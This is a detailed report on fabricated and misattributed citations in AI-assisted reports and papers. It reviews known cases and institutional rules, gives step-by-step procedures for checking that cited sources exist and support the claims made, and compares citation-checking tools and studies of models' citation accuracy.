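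Of the 94 respondents, 86 said authors were mainly responsible for accurate citations, and only three said reviewers were. Yet 39 said they pasted ready-made reference records from a database or another paper into their own papers without checking them. Among the 75 who used AI tools, 13 admitted citing AI-suggested papers they had not read. So most reviewers leave the references to authors, many of whom don't check them either.

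Nearly three-quarters of the respondents thought that peer review was bad at finding citation errors, and 24 of the 30 reviewers said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. This may be because fake references were rare in the papers they reviewed, or because they did not look for them.

### Cases with a thinner record

Other cases show how common the errors were in a document but much less about how it was reviewed. South Africa's government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after at least six of the draft's 67 sources turned out to be invented. In one report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong.

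Based on these counts, a reviewer who looked up ten of the South African sources at random would have had at least a 64% chance of picking an invented one. Checking ten random footnotes in ENISA's report would have given about a 42% chance of finding a wrong one. Ten searches would take less than an hour, so both reviews could have had a fair chance of catching the problem with little effort.

The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report also contained fabricated citations, which were identified only after publication, according to Ansari. GPTZero exposed faulty references in reports by KPMG and EY, two of the largest accounting and consulting firms. GPTZero sells a detection tool, so it gains from finding errors in well-known documents. Anyone can check whether a reference is false, but the cases the company publicises are a poor basis for estimating how common such errors are.

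### Which explanation fits

| Review | What the reviewers did or had to do | Who found the errors | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's own staff | Compare AI output with the sources | An academic and a journalist | They had the step and did not carry it out properly |
| The Australian department | Comment on the draft; staff tested some links | The same | No step that could find an invented book |
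| Sullivan & Cromwell | Check all AI output; review all citations | Another law firm | They had the step and did not carry it out properly |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Judge the quality of the research | GPTZero | Probably no step for references |

The two professional firms had suitable rules and broke them. Sullivan & Cromwell filed the motion even though its rules were especially strict. Another instruction to verify citations would have made little difference there, because the firm's manual and training each already included one. The firm had no way to tell, before filing, whether anyone had followed these instructions.

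The reviewers at the conference and the government department, by contrast, may have done everything the process required and still had little chance of finding an invented source. Checking that each source exists would give them a better chance, but it would only have partly fixed the department's problem, because Carney's article is real and would have passed.

It is harder to show that people assumed someone else was checking, because that depends on what they were thinking, but there are some signs of it. In the letter asking for the refund, DEWR wrote that it had "expected the highest level of quality assurance" from Deloitte. A client with that expectation may well limit its own review to broken links. In the survey, reviewers relied on authors in much the same way. This explanation probably works together with the other two, because people are more likely to leave out a step, or skip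 it, if they think somebody has already done it.

A fourth possibility is that someone carried out the right check and missed the error. Deloitte's September letter describes a review that caught only some mistakes, and the same may be true of Sullivan & Cromwell's citation review. This is a poor explanation for an invented book, but a better one for a wrong page number or a slightly altered quotation, which a tired reviewer can miss even with the source open.

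### What the new rules require

Institutions have responded with rules that require a check, a declaration or a penalty, and sometimes a combination. The table covers the main types.

| Rule | Does it require a check? | Does it require a declaration? | Is there a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2026 | Yes, by the conference | Not the main purpose | Rejection without review |
| arXiv's bans | No, although authors have a reason to check | Not the main purpose | Loss of the right to submit |
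| Court certification | Yes, by the lawyer | Yes | Court sanctions |
| Publishers' AI policies | No | Yes | Depends on the publisher |
| Canadian procurement terms | No | Yes | Depends on the contract |

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs leading conferences on language technology. Rao and colleagues cite a study that found more than ten times as many hallucinated references in ACL papers in 2025 as in 2024. For its 2026 conference, ACL introduced reference checks and desk rejections, in which the organisers turn a paper down before it reaches the reviewers. This adds the step that conferences were missing, because the organisers check references themselves instead of relying on volunteers who think it is someone else's job.

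Checking references takes considerable work, even with software to narrow the search. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to review the 2,530 references their program had flagged, and fewer than a third were invalid. But researchers seem willing to accept automated checks. In the survey, 70% strongly supported them at submission and 3% opposed them.

arXiv, the preprint repository, has chosen to ban authors instead. A ban takes effect only after someone has found the false reference, so it depends on readers or software doing the check that the authors skipped. It may still make authors more careful. It could also fall on people who copied a bad reference from an earlier paper, as the authors of the 16 papers with the wrong title may have done. How fair the bans are will depend on how well arXiv can tell an invented reference from a garbled one.

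Some judges have added requirements to the general duty that comes with signing a filing. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they would use no generative AI in their filings or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The second option commits the lawyer to a particular source check as well as a declaration. Dietderich's letter cites a local rule of the New York bankruptcy court, 9011-1(d), as one source of his responsibility for the accuracy of the firm's filings.

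Courts have also penalized lawyers for faulty AI drafts since at least 2023. Rao and colleagues recall *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court sanctioned a lawyer that year for submitting cases invented by ChatGPT. The researcher Damien Charlotin has since catalogued more than a thousand cases involving AI hallucinations, according to Above the Law. Certification and sanctions have not stopped the problem. They may have reduced it, but we can't tell from a count of known cases, because lawyers now use AI more and their opponents have learned to look for its mistakes.

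Disclosure alone is the weakest of these measures for finding errors. Xu and colleagues list *Nature*, *Science* and IEEE, a large engineering publisher, among those that require authors to disclose their use of AI. An author can comply and still submit an invented reference. A disclosure is useful mainly if it leads an editor to check the references more closely and the editor has time to do so.

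Disclosure terms in Canadian procurement apply the same idea to suppliers, who have to tell the government that they are using AI. The Australian case gives some idea of how much this would help. Deloitte had asked for and received DEWR's permission to use AI to analyse computer code, but it didn't mention using AI on the citations, which broke its own policy on telling clients. When the errors came out, Deloitte's staff described them as poorly transcribed references. DEWR complained in September that nobody had told it AI was the cause.

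A general statement that the supplier had used AI would have been accurate but of little use, since the department already knew about its use on the code. The terms would have had to cover each task, including those a consultant regards as tidying up. Even the corrected report may fall short of this. In its cover letter, Deloitte mentioned a new note about the agreed use of AI on the code, but none about the use that had caused the errors.

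The department's most effective response may have been financial. It had tied the final payment to a report that met professional standards, which gave it grounds to ask for the money back. It also asked Deloitte for a publishable statement of how the firm had verified the citations. In its reply, Deloitte described who had directed the new review and what had changed in the report, but not how anyone had checked individual references.

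There is little evidence so far on whether any of these rules reduces errors. The number of papers ACL rejects will show how strictly it enforces its rule, but rejections could also rise because authors are careless or the software flags too much. A better test would use the same method to search for invented references in papers published before and after the change. The ACL study that Rao and colleagues cite covers 2024 and 2025, and the arXiv figures from Zhao and colleagues also end in 2025, so both could serve as a baseline. Courts and government purchasers are harder to study because they have no comparable count of unnoticed errors.

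## Checking that each cited source exists

The NeurIPS reviewers and the Australian department had no step for confirming that a cited work exists. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL 2026 found references to nonexistent works in more than 100 already accepted papers. Checking that a work exists requires little knowledge of the subject, and software can do much of it. But many of the available programs also flag a large share of valid references, so a person has to check what they flag.

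### The procedure

These steps work for one reviewer with a browser or for an office with its own software. They should come after the final formatting, because the nonexistent books cited in Deloitte's report apparently entered it at that stage.

1. Extract every reference, including those in footnotes, captions, appendices and links in the text.
2. Open the identifier or web address of each one.
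3. Compare the title, authors, journal or publisher, and year with the record that opens.
4. If nothing opens, or the record does not match, search for the title in at least two places.
5. Have a person decide whether each remaining source is real, real but wrongly described, or impossible to find.

Badalova and Mayr list poor extraction from PDFs among the common problems with checking tools. If a program joins two references or loses half a title at a page break, it will search for a reference that isn't in the paper. Counting the references by hand and comparing the total with the program's list catches some of these failures.

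In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) used almost the same order to check 641 references that three AI tools had suggested in mid-2025. They looked up the DOI first, tried the link if the DOI failed, and searched by title only if neither worked. They classed 211 references as perfect, 408 as real papers with at least one wrong detail, and 22 as fabricated. Nine of the 408 had no working DOI or link, so only the title search showed that they were real.

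Their order of checks can miss invented references that carry another paper's DOI. In 54 cases, the paper that opened differed from the reference in title, first author, year and journal. The researchers counted these as real papers with wrong details, but some may have been invented. If all 54 were, the fabrication rate would be 12% instead of 3%. A title search is therefore necessary when the wrong record opens as well as when nothing does.

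The comparison in step 3 should allow for some differences. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) requires the title to match strictly but accepts ordinary variations in authors' names. It also allows for a different year or venue when a preprint later appears in a journal.

Authors' names often reveal that a reference with a believable title is fabricated. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, ran the 100 false NeurIPS references through a checker that compares each one with the closest real paper. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average similarity was 62 for titles but only 8 for authors. The checker flagged 94 references, 28 of them only as partial matches. All six that it passed had titles almost identical to a real paper's. For two of the six, it had failed to extract any authors and used the title's score instead.

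A mismatch in the authors is still only a reason to look more closely, as references to *CiteAudit* show. One version of that paper lists Kaiwen Shi first and does not include Zhengqing Yuan. Rao and colleagues cite it with Yuan as the first author, probably because they used an earlier version. Neralla and colleagues also put Yuan first, but they change Kaiwen Shi to Kexin Shi and Zheyuan Zhang to Zhaonan Zhang. A strict comparison of names would flag both references, even though Rao and colleagues' is probably correct for its date and Neralla and colleagues' cites a real paper with two wrong first names.

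### Why a working link is not enough

A working link can lead to a different real paper from the one cited, as it did in about a third of Ansari's sample. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a collection of sound and faulty references and tested several ways of telling them apart. On a set of 1,119 references, a program that only looked up each DOI caught just 21.8% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the sound ones.

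The program missed so many because it tested only whether the DOI existed. A false reference with another paper's DOI, or with no DOI, would pass. The researchers made most of the faulty references by altering real ones and included roughly equal numbers of each type, so the share the program misses in an ordinary draft could be quite different. But it would still pass these two kinds of false reference in any draft.

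Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) describe their citation-checking tool in *CITECHECK*. If the address in a reference opens a real paper whose title is unlike the one cited, another language model examines the case before the tool gives a verdict. A human reviewer can also compare the title on the page with the one in the reference. If a reference has both a DOI and a link, the reviewer should open both, since Hell and colleagues found that they may lead to different papers.

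Some websites redirect any unknown address to their home page. A program may record that as a working link, but a person would notice that the cited report is not there.

### Invented web addresses

A dead link may point to a page that never existed or to one that its owner has since moved or deleted. Rao and colleagues told the two cases apart using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. They classed a dead address as invented if the archive had never saved a copy, and as out of date if it had.

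They applied this test to answers from ten AI systems, all of which could search the web. Between 5% and 18% of the addresses were dead, and between 3% and 13% counted as invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invented addresses in its "deep research" mode, which runs many searches and writes a long report. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research tool were dead, but only 3.5% counted as invented, so most of its dead links had probably worked once.

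These rates may be too high or too low, although Rao and colleagues describe them as lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would count as invented if it later disappeared. This might happen with local council minutes or small charities' reports. The researchers also left out some dead addresses that their program could not classify, which lowers the rates. A reviewer should treat a dead address with no archived copy as probably invented and ask the writer about it.

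In a second experiment, three models could test their own links and replace the bad ones before answering. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, 7.5% of links were still dead because it kept generating addresses that the checker had already rejected. An office that drafts with AI could therefore remove most dead links before the review, but it would need a capable model and someone to check the result.

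The figures below 1% exclude addresses that the checker could not classify, which made up about 10% of Gemini's addresses and 20% of those from each of the other two models. Many belonged to academic publishers that block automated visitors. The researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses from an earlier run in an automated browser and found that 32% showed a real page, 57% were blocked and 11% were dead.

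They counted the blocked addresses as not dead, for a total of 89%. But a site that blocks programs may also block them at an invented address, so a block shows that the site exists, but not that the page does. A person should open these addresses in an ordinary browser or search the publisher's site for the title. Addresses that failed to connect are more suspect, since nearly half of them were dead.

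### Newer models

Newer models have replaced all those that Rao and colleagues tested, and newer measurements differ on how much has changed. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports and found that more than 94% of the links from the strongest ones worked. Hell and colleagues repeated one of their eight projects with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 in July 2026 and found no errors in 40 references, a clear improvement on the mid-2025 tools, which got only a third of their references fully right. But with a sample of 40, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

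*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports much worse results. For the study's five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, partly because it answered only about half the time.

Some of the disagreement may depend on whether the model looked anything up. Hell and colleagues think that better search tools and more computing time probably explain much of the improvement they found. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) asked that model for 20 references on each of 1,000 papers and found that more of them could be verified at a higher reasoning setting, even though the model had no access to search.

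A reviewer usually can't tell from a draft whether the model searched the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3 searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. A writer's use of a recent chatbot is therefore not enough reason to skip checking that the cited sources exist.

### Five tools tested on 104 references

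Badalova and Mayr tested five reference-checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked each reference by hand and judged 71 to be sound and 33 to be faulty, with problems such as wrong titles, mismatched authors and incorrect DOIs.

The table shows what each tool flagged. The last two columns apply the same rates to the 40-page brief, assuming two of its 60 references are fabricated and the other 58 are sound.

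| Tool | Faulty references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | True flags in the brief | False alarms in the brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) | 1.9 | 29 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) | 1.9 | 28 |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) | 1.8 | 23 |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) | 1.5 | 43 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) | 1.1 | 16 |

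RefChecker found all but one of the faulty references in the test, but it also flagged half of the sound ones. Nearly half of its flags were right. In the brief, the same accuracy would produce about two true flags and 29 false alarms, so only about one flag in 16 would be right. The share of false flags rises as faulty references become rarer, and only one in 30 references in the brief is faulty, compared with almost a third in the test.

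HalRef flagged sound references about as often as faulty ones, which is no better than chance. Its designers built it for papers in one conference's format, which may explain the poor result if the test documents used other formats.

With so many false alarms, a reviewer could easily stop taking the flags seriously. If RefChecker's 31 flags came in random order, there would be a 45% chance that the first ten were all false. A reviewer who had just cleared ten real papers might well skim the other 21, which would include both fabricated ones. The reviewer would also still have to look up half the reference list, so the tool would save less work than it seems to. Kim and colleagues argue that the false-alarm rate matters most in deciding whether a tool is usable, because a person has to review every flag.

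A false alarm can also harm the writer if nobody checks it. ICLR 2026 ran an automated checker on its submissions and rejected papers with confirmed hallucinations, but Kim and colleagues note that the conference reported a significant false-positive rate. Reviewers should ask the writer about a flagged citation before making an accusation.

The test included only 71 sound references, so RefChecker's actual false-alarm rate could be from about 39% to 62%, which would mean 23 to 36 false alarms in the brief. This range understates the uncertainty, because 26 of the 33 faulty references came from a single document. The faulty set also included real papers with wrong details, so the detection rates may differ for wholly invented works.

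However, larger tests suggest that a false-alarm rate near 50% is not a fluke. Shi and colleagues collected 2,889 sound references and 467 faulty ones from real papers. GPTZero's tool found 72% of the faulty references but flagged 47% of the sound ones. The hand check by GPTZero's staff is therefore essential to its NeurIPS findings.

### How to reduce the false alarms

When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three databases, it caught 97% of the faulty references but also flagged 48% of the sound ones, probably because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. Every database has gaps, so a failed search should lead to another search.

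Shi and colleagues designed their own tool this way. It first searches the web, then tries Google Scholar and publishers' records if it cannot confirm the reference there. It flags the reference only if both stages fail. On the same real papers, it found 444 of the 467 faulty references (95%) and flagged 149 of the 2,889 sound ones (5%). In the brief, that would mean about two correct flags and three false alarms. At the speed they report, the tool would check all 60 references in just over a minute.

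Kim and colleagues got a similar result with a program that checked each reference against its record and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. The best version caught 99% of the faulty references and flagged 3.7% of the sound ones. They treat these figures as the best anyone should expect, because they developed the program alongside the test.

Both teams tested their own tools, so an office should try a tool on some of its old reports before relying on these figures. Results on artificial errors are an especially poor guide. Shi and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which flagged none of the 3,586 sound references in their artificial test but 48% of the sound ones from real papers. GPTZero's false-alarm rate also rose, from 17% to 47%, although it caught the same share of faulty references in both tests, which is why Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial test is realistic.

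Adding databases does not help much if the program uses them badly. RefChecker searches five databases and HalluCiteChecker only three, yet RefChecker had far more false alarms. This is partly because many tools give the same warning for a work they cannot find and a work with the wrong year. Kim and colleagues found that which tool ranked first depended on which errors were counted as hallucinations. Reviewers can avoid much of this confusion by keeping two lists, one of wrong details to correct and one of works that nobody has found.

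*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) separates unverified references into those with DOIs that lead nowhere, those that partly resemble a real work, and those that resemble nothing in the databases. Partial matches often come from garbled text, and correcting the title may be enough to verify them. The last group deserves the most time, although it could include a real but obscure report.

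For the 31 flags in the brief, a reviewer could search for each title in a second index and then in a general search engine, which should quickly clear most of the genuine journal articles. A result counts only if it is the work itself or a catalogue record of it, because other reference lists can repeat the same error. The 16 papers that cited one study under a wrong title, for example, would have seemed to confirm each other.

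Language models that judge references from memory tend to flag papers published after their training ended, so a draft with many recent sources will get extra false alarms. Badalova and Mayr point out that general AI-text detectors are no use here because they do not check whether a reference exists.

### Sources that databases miss

Most of the tests used references from scientific papers, which scholarly databases cover well. A policy brief may instead rely on grey literature (reports that governments, charities and companies publish outside journals and commercial publishing), old books, court decisions and internal documents. Khajavi and colleagues warn that their tool may work less well in fields with poorer indexing, and 85% of the references in their test led to arXiv.

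If 20 of the brief's 60 references are of these kinds and none is in a scholarly database, a tool that searches only those databases will flag all 20, even if every one is real. Exempting these references because the software cannot check them would also be a mistake, since that exemption would have missed Deloitte's invented book.

The writer should have seen each of these sources, so the reviewer can reasonably ask for proof. What counts as proof depends on the source:

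| Source | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|
| Report outside the scholarly databases | The file from the publisher's own site, or a copy showing the title page, date and publishing body |
| Old book | A library catalogue record, and a scan of the title page and the cited page |
| Court decision | The full decision from the court or an established legal database, with the case name and citation checked against it |
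| Internal document | A copy with its date and version, or confirmation from the person who keeps the file |
| Web page | A saved copy with the date on which the writer read it |

Neither a chatbot's summary of a document nor a quotation the writer has pasted into an email counts as a copy of it. If an internal document is confidential, someone with permission to see it should check the title, date and version, and record the check. For court decisions, the reviewer has to compare the case name as well as the number, because a wrong number, like the one Deloitte gave for *Amato*, can belong to a real decision about something else.

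Web pages are easiest to save while the writer still has them open. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. If neither the writer nor anyone else can find a source, the reference should come out of the brief, even though the work may exist. The claim it supported then needs another source or has to come out too.

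## Checking that the source supports the claim as worded

To catch a misuse like Deloitte's of Terry Carney's article, a reviewer has to compare the source with the sentence that cites it, because confirming that the source exists would not have exposed the problem. This support check takes longer than looking up a title, and it is easy to do badly because a sentence that repeats a source's vocabulary and numbers looks right at a glance.

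### The procedure

The reviewer takes one sentence at a time, with the source open beside the draft.

1. Split the sentence into single claims, each of which could be right or wrong on its own.
2. Find the passage in the source that covers each claim, and copy it word for word with its page number.
3. Compare the claim with the passage on six fixed points: the number and its unit, the population, the date, the strength of certainty, whether one thing caused another or merely went with it, and who said it.
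4. Search the source for the exact words of every quotation.
5. Fail any claim for which the source has no supporting passage.

An example in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows why the splitting matters. An AI research tool wrote that the accounting firm PwC had announced a three-year, $1 billion investment in AI, and that this was roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The press release it cited supports the claim about the investment but doesn't contain the percentage. A reviewer who found "$1 billion" in the press release and stopped there would have passed the whole sentence.

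Copying the passage also keeps a reviewer from repeating the draft's version of the source, which can happen when they summarize the source after reading the draft. Hirsch and colleagues' checking software guards against this by rejecting any supporting passage that does not match the source character for character.

The six points cover the details that are easiest to change while staying on the same subject. "Population" means the people, places or things that the finding applies to. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives its citation-checking model a similar list that includes conditions, scale, dates, denominators and qualifications. The denominator is worth checking whenever the draft contains a percentage, since 6% of patients and 6% of appointments are different quantities. The instructions in *CompareDR* also treat support for one part of a claim as only partial support,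 and they distinguish a page that failed to load from a page that contradicts the claim. A human reviewer should do the same and list a source that won't open as unchecked.

For quotations, searching for four or five consecutive words usually works better than searching for the whole sentence, because line breaks and hyphens can defeat a longer search. If the source is a scan with no searchable text, the reviewer has to read the page. Reading for sense would not have exposed the false quotation in Ehrlich's brief. Rao and colleagues describe quoted text that does not appear on the cited page as a separate kind of failure, but leave measuring it to other studies. When the words are there, the surrounding sentences are also worth reading, because the source's writer may be quoting someone else to disagree with them.

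It is fair to fail a claim when no passage turns up, even if the source is 200 pages long, because the writer is supposed to have read it and can supply the page number in a minute. A failed claim may still be true. In another of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, a report gave the average duration of central banks' investments and cited a World Bank survey, but the figures came from notes that cited a different World Bank document. The writer could have fixed the citation by changing the reference.

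### A worked paragraph

Suppose the 40-page brief cites an evaluation of text reminders for jobseekers. Both the source passage and the AI paragraph below are invented. The source reads:

> Between March and August 2023, four rural job centres sent text reminders to 412 jobseekers who had volunteered to receive them. The share of appointments they missed fell from 24% before the reminders to 18% after. People who opened most of the messages were more likely to find work within six months than those who did not. The centres' managers told us that the reminders had probably saved staff time, but we did not measure this.

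The brief reads:

> In 2023, jobseekers missed 6% fewer appointments after job centres began sending them text reminders. The reminders also helped people to find work within six months. The evaluation found that they had probably saved staff time.

The paragraph is on topic, and each of its sentences has a matching sentence in the source. It still contains four errors.

| Point | Source | Brief | Result |
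|---|---|---|---|
| Number and unit | A fall from 24% to 18% | 6% fewer | Wrong unit |
| Population | 412 volunteers at four rural centres | Jobseekers | Too broad |
| Date | March to August 2023 | 2023 | Correct |
| Certainty | "Probably" saved time | "Probably" saved time | Correct |
| Cause or association | People who opened the messages were likelier to find work | The reminders helped people to find work | Cause added |
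| Who said it | The managers; the evaluators did not measure it | The evaluation | Wrong speaker |

The number is the easiest to get wrong, because a reviewer who subtracts 18 from 24 gets six and may think this confirms the draft. The fall from 24% to 18% is six percentage points, which is 25% of the original figure, so the brief makes the reminders look about a quarter as effective as they were.

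The other three errors make the evidence look better than it is. People who volunteer for reminders may be more likely to act on them than jobseekers in general. Those who open their messages may also be keener to find a job, and might have found one without reminders. The brief also presents the managers' opinion about staff time as a result, although the evaluators wrote that they had not measured it. The sentence still looks careful because the brief kept the word "probably".

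A corrected version would be only slightly longer:

> In 2023, four rural job centres sent text reminders to jobseekers who had volunteered for them. The share of appointments these people missed fell from 24% to 18%. Those who opened most of the messages were more likely to find work within six months than those who did not. Managers thought the reminders had probably saved staff time, but the evaluation did not measure this.

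### Real pages that do not support the claim

A checklist that covers only whether a source is real and on topic would miss all four errors. *Cited but Not Verified*, a study PwC researchers released in May 2026, suggests that it would also miss a great many errors in practice. The researchers had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Software then opened each cited page and tested whether the link worked, whether the page was about the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

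For the 11 frontier models (the most advanced ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The table lists five of the 11 models.

| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
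| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

If a reviewer checked 100 of GPT-5.4's citations only for whether each page was real and relevant, about 94 would pass. On these figures, at least 46 of those 94 would not support the claims they were cited for.

The share of supported claims also fell as the models searched more. The researchers capped the number of tool calls (single actions such as running a search) that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could make. When the cap rose from two to 150, it fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The average fall was 42 percentage points, which the abstract gives as "approximately 42%". Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers think a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

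The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The tables give percentages but not the number of citations, so the 80% for Opus 4.6 could be four out of five. The two experiments also disagree: GPT-5.4 reached 48% in the main test, where the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, but never got above 37% in the other experiment with a cap of 70 or more. Longer searches may also produce more specific claims, which are harder to support. Still, support declined fairly steadily for both models, so a long list of sources is no reason to check a draft less carefully.

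### How far to trust the 39% to 77%

A language model judged whether each page supported its claim. The researchers adjusted this model after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they do not report how often its judgments matched theirs. Several features of the test probably made the tested models look worse than they were.

One is how the software matched citations to sentences. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to all the preceding uncited sentences. A paragraph might open with the writer's own general remark, continue with two facts from a report, and end with one citation. The software would test all three sentences against the report, and the opening remark would probably fail.

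The software also tested each sentence against one source at a time. If a sentence combined facts from two sources and cited both, neither page would contain everything in it, so it could fail twice. The judging model apparently received each sentence without the surrounding text, which is a problem for one such as "It rose by a third the following year". Uncertain verdicts counted as failures.

The model used to judge relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of each source, roughly two pages. The study does not state whether the same limit applied when judging support. If it did, a claim from page 30 of a report would have been marked unsupported even if it was accurate.

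The check was also somewhat lenient, since a claim could pass if its facts were merely "consistent" with the page. The study describes 130 research questions, but the models' success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, fit 30 questions per model and not 130, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The gap between 39% and 77% is too wide to dismiss for this reason, although part of it may reflect where each model tends to put its citations.

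### Why other tests give different figures

Older tests of older systems gave better results. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that the cited page supported 78% to 90% of statements from four deep research agents. *ResearcherBench* (2025) found 69% to 86% for five such agents, and *ReportBench* (2025) found 79% for OpenAI's research agent and 73% for Google's.

It would be surprising if models had become this much worse in a year, so most of the difference probably comes from the tests.

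| Study | Systems tested | Supported | How the test treated citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Four research agents | 78–90% | A model picked out each statement with its link and merged duplicates |
| *ResearcherBench* | Five research agents | 69–86% | A model picked out each claim with its link, and the judge could see the surrounding text |
| *Cited but Not Verified* | 11 frontier models | 39–77% | A citation also covered the uncited sentences before it |
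| Hirsch and colleagues | Three open-source research systems | 7–59% | A sentence that needed a citation and had none counted as a failure |

In the two 2025 tests in the table, a model matched each link to a claim, so an opening remark was less likely to count against the report. *ResearcherBench* scored only claims with a citation, which excludes many of the claims in these reports.

Hirsch and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. They scored Nvidia's AI-Q in two ways, using the same reports on 50 questions. Of the sentences that needed a citation, 64.5% were fully supported by the citations they had (citation recall). Of the citations given, 87.6% were good ones (citation precision).

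Support rates also differ between systems. Using the same method for both, *DeepResearch Bench* found 94% support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search and 39% for a search model from Perplexity. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a very small model and found that the cited sources supported 58% of its claims at best. Support depended on how much of each source the model had seen. This is a plausible reason for failures in larger systems too, since a model that has read only a search extract can cite the right report but guess at its contents.

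### The human rate

Even at 90% support, the best result for a research agent in these tests, 15 of the brief's 150 claims would fail. At the rates in *Cited but Not Verified*, between 35 and 92 would fail. At the human error rate that Baethge and Jergas found in medical journals, about one claim in six, about 25 would fail.

The human rate therefore falls inside the range for AI, but the two are not directly comparable. In the medical studies, people read the sources and counted minor errors that a yes-or-no test by a model might pass. The articles had also been edited and peer reviewed, while the AI reports came straight from the model. So it is still unclear whether people or AI misuse sources more often, but a reviewer should expect more than a few errors in a draft of this length, whoever wrote it.

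### Summaries that broaden the findings

There is a more direct comparison for one kind of misstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 AI summaries with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They used ten models, the newest from early 2025, and looked for three changes that make a finding broader:

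- The summary drops the number or group, so that a result about some of the people in a study becomes a statement about people in general, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- The summary changes the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample sounds like a permanent fact.
- The summary turns a description into advice, as when "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

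ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek broadened the findings in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Anthropic's Claude models did so least often. The most common change was to drop the number from a result.

When the prompt told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion nearly doubled. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 summaries contained one after a plain request, and 80 did after a request for accuracy. An office therefore cannot rely on an instruction in its prompt as a substitute for checking that the source supports the claim.

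For the human comparison, Peters and Chin-Yee used expert summaries of 100 medical articles, taken from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries, which came from GPT models and DeepSeek, as in the experts'. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely". A reviewer checking the number and its unit should question that phrase, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. When an outcome is common, multiplying its odds by five multiplies its probability by much less than five.

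Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader statements were justified, so their results do not mean that up to 73% of the summaries were false. Many readers would forgive a change of tense, but dropping the group or adding advice is more serious in a policy brief because the reader may act on it. The models tested are now old. The newer ones tended to do worse than the older ones, but that is weak evidence about models released since.

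Models misstate news articles as well as scientific abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee cite an earlier test of AI news summaries in which misrepresentation rates ranged from 15% for GPT models to 34% for Gemini.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found that newer models also exaggerate how much a cited paper covers. Zyskind asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions. The questions came from papers that a conference had just accepted, so they were probably new. In 43 cases, a system described a cited paper as answering the question fully, or as differing from it in only one main respect, such as the method or the outcome measured. Thirty-four of those descriptions were wrong.

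For example, one question was whether a few of a person's past decisions could help a model predict what private information they would share. The answer cited a paper that had tested other privacy settings and used a much longer history for each person. The paper is on the same subject as the question, so a reviewer checking only for relevance would accept the citation.

The rate of 34 in 43 does not apply to ordinary drafts, because Zyskind chose questions that nobody was likely to have answered. When he took questions that published papers had answered and changed only one part of each, most of the models' claims of a close match were right. The reviewer should still read a sentence such as "previous research has already shown this" carefully, and check what the cited paper tested as well as what it found.

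### Where research agents introduce the errors

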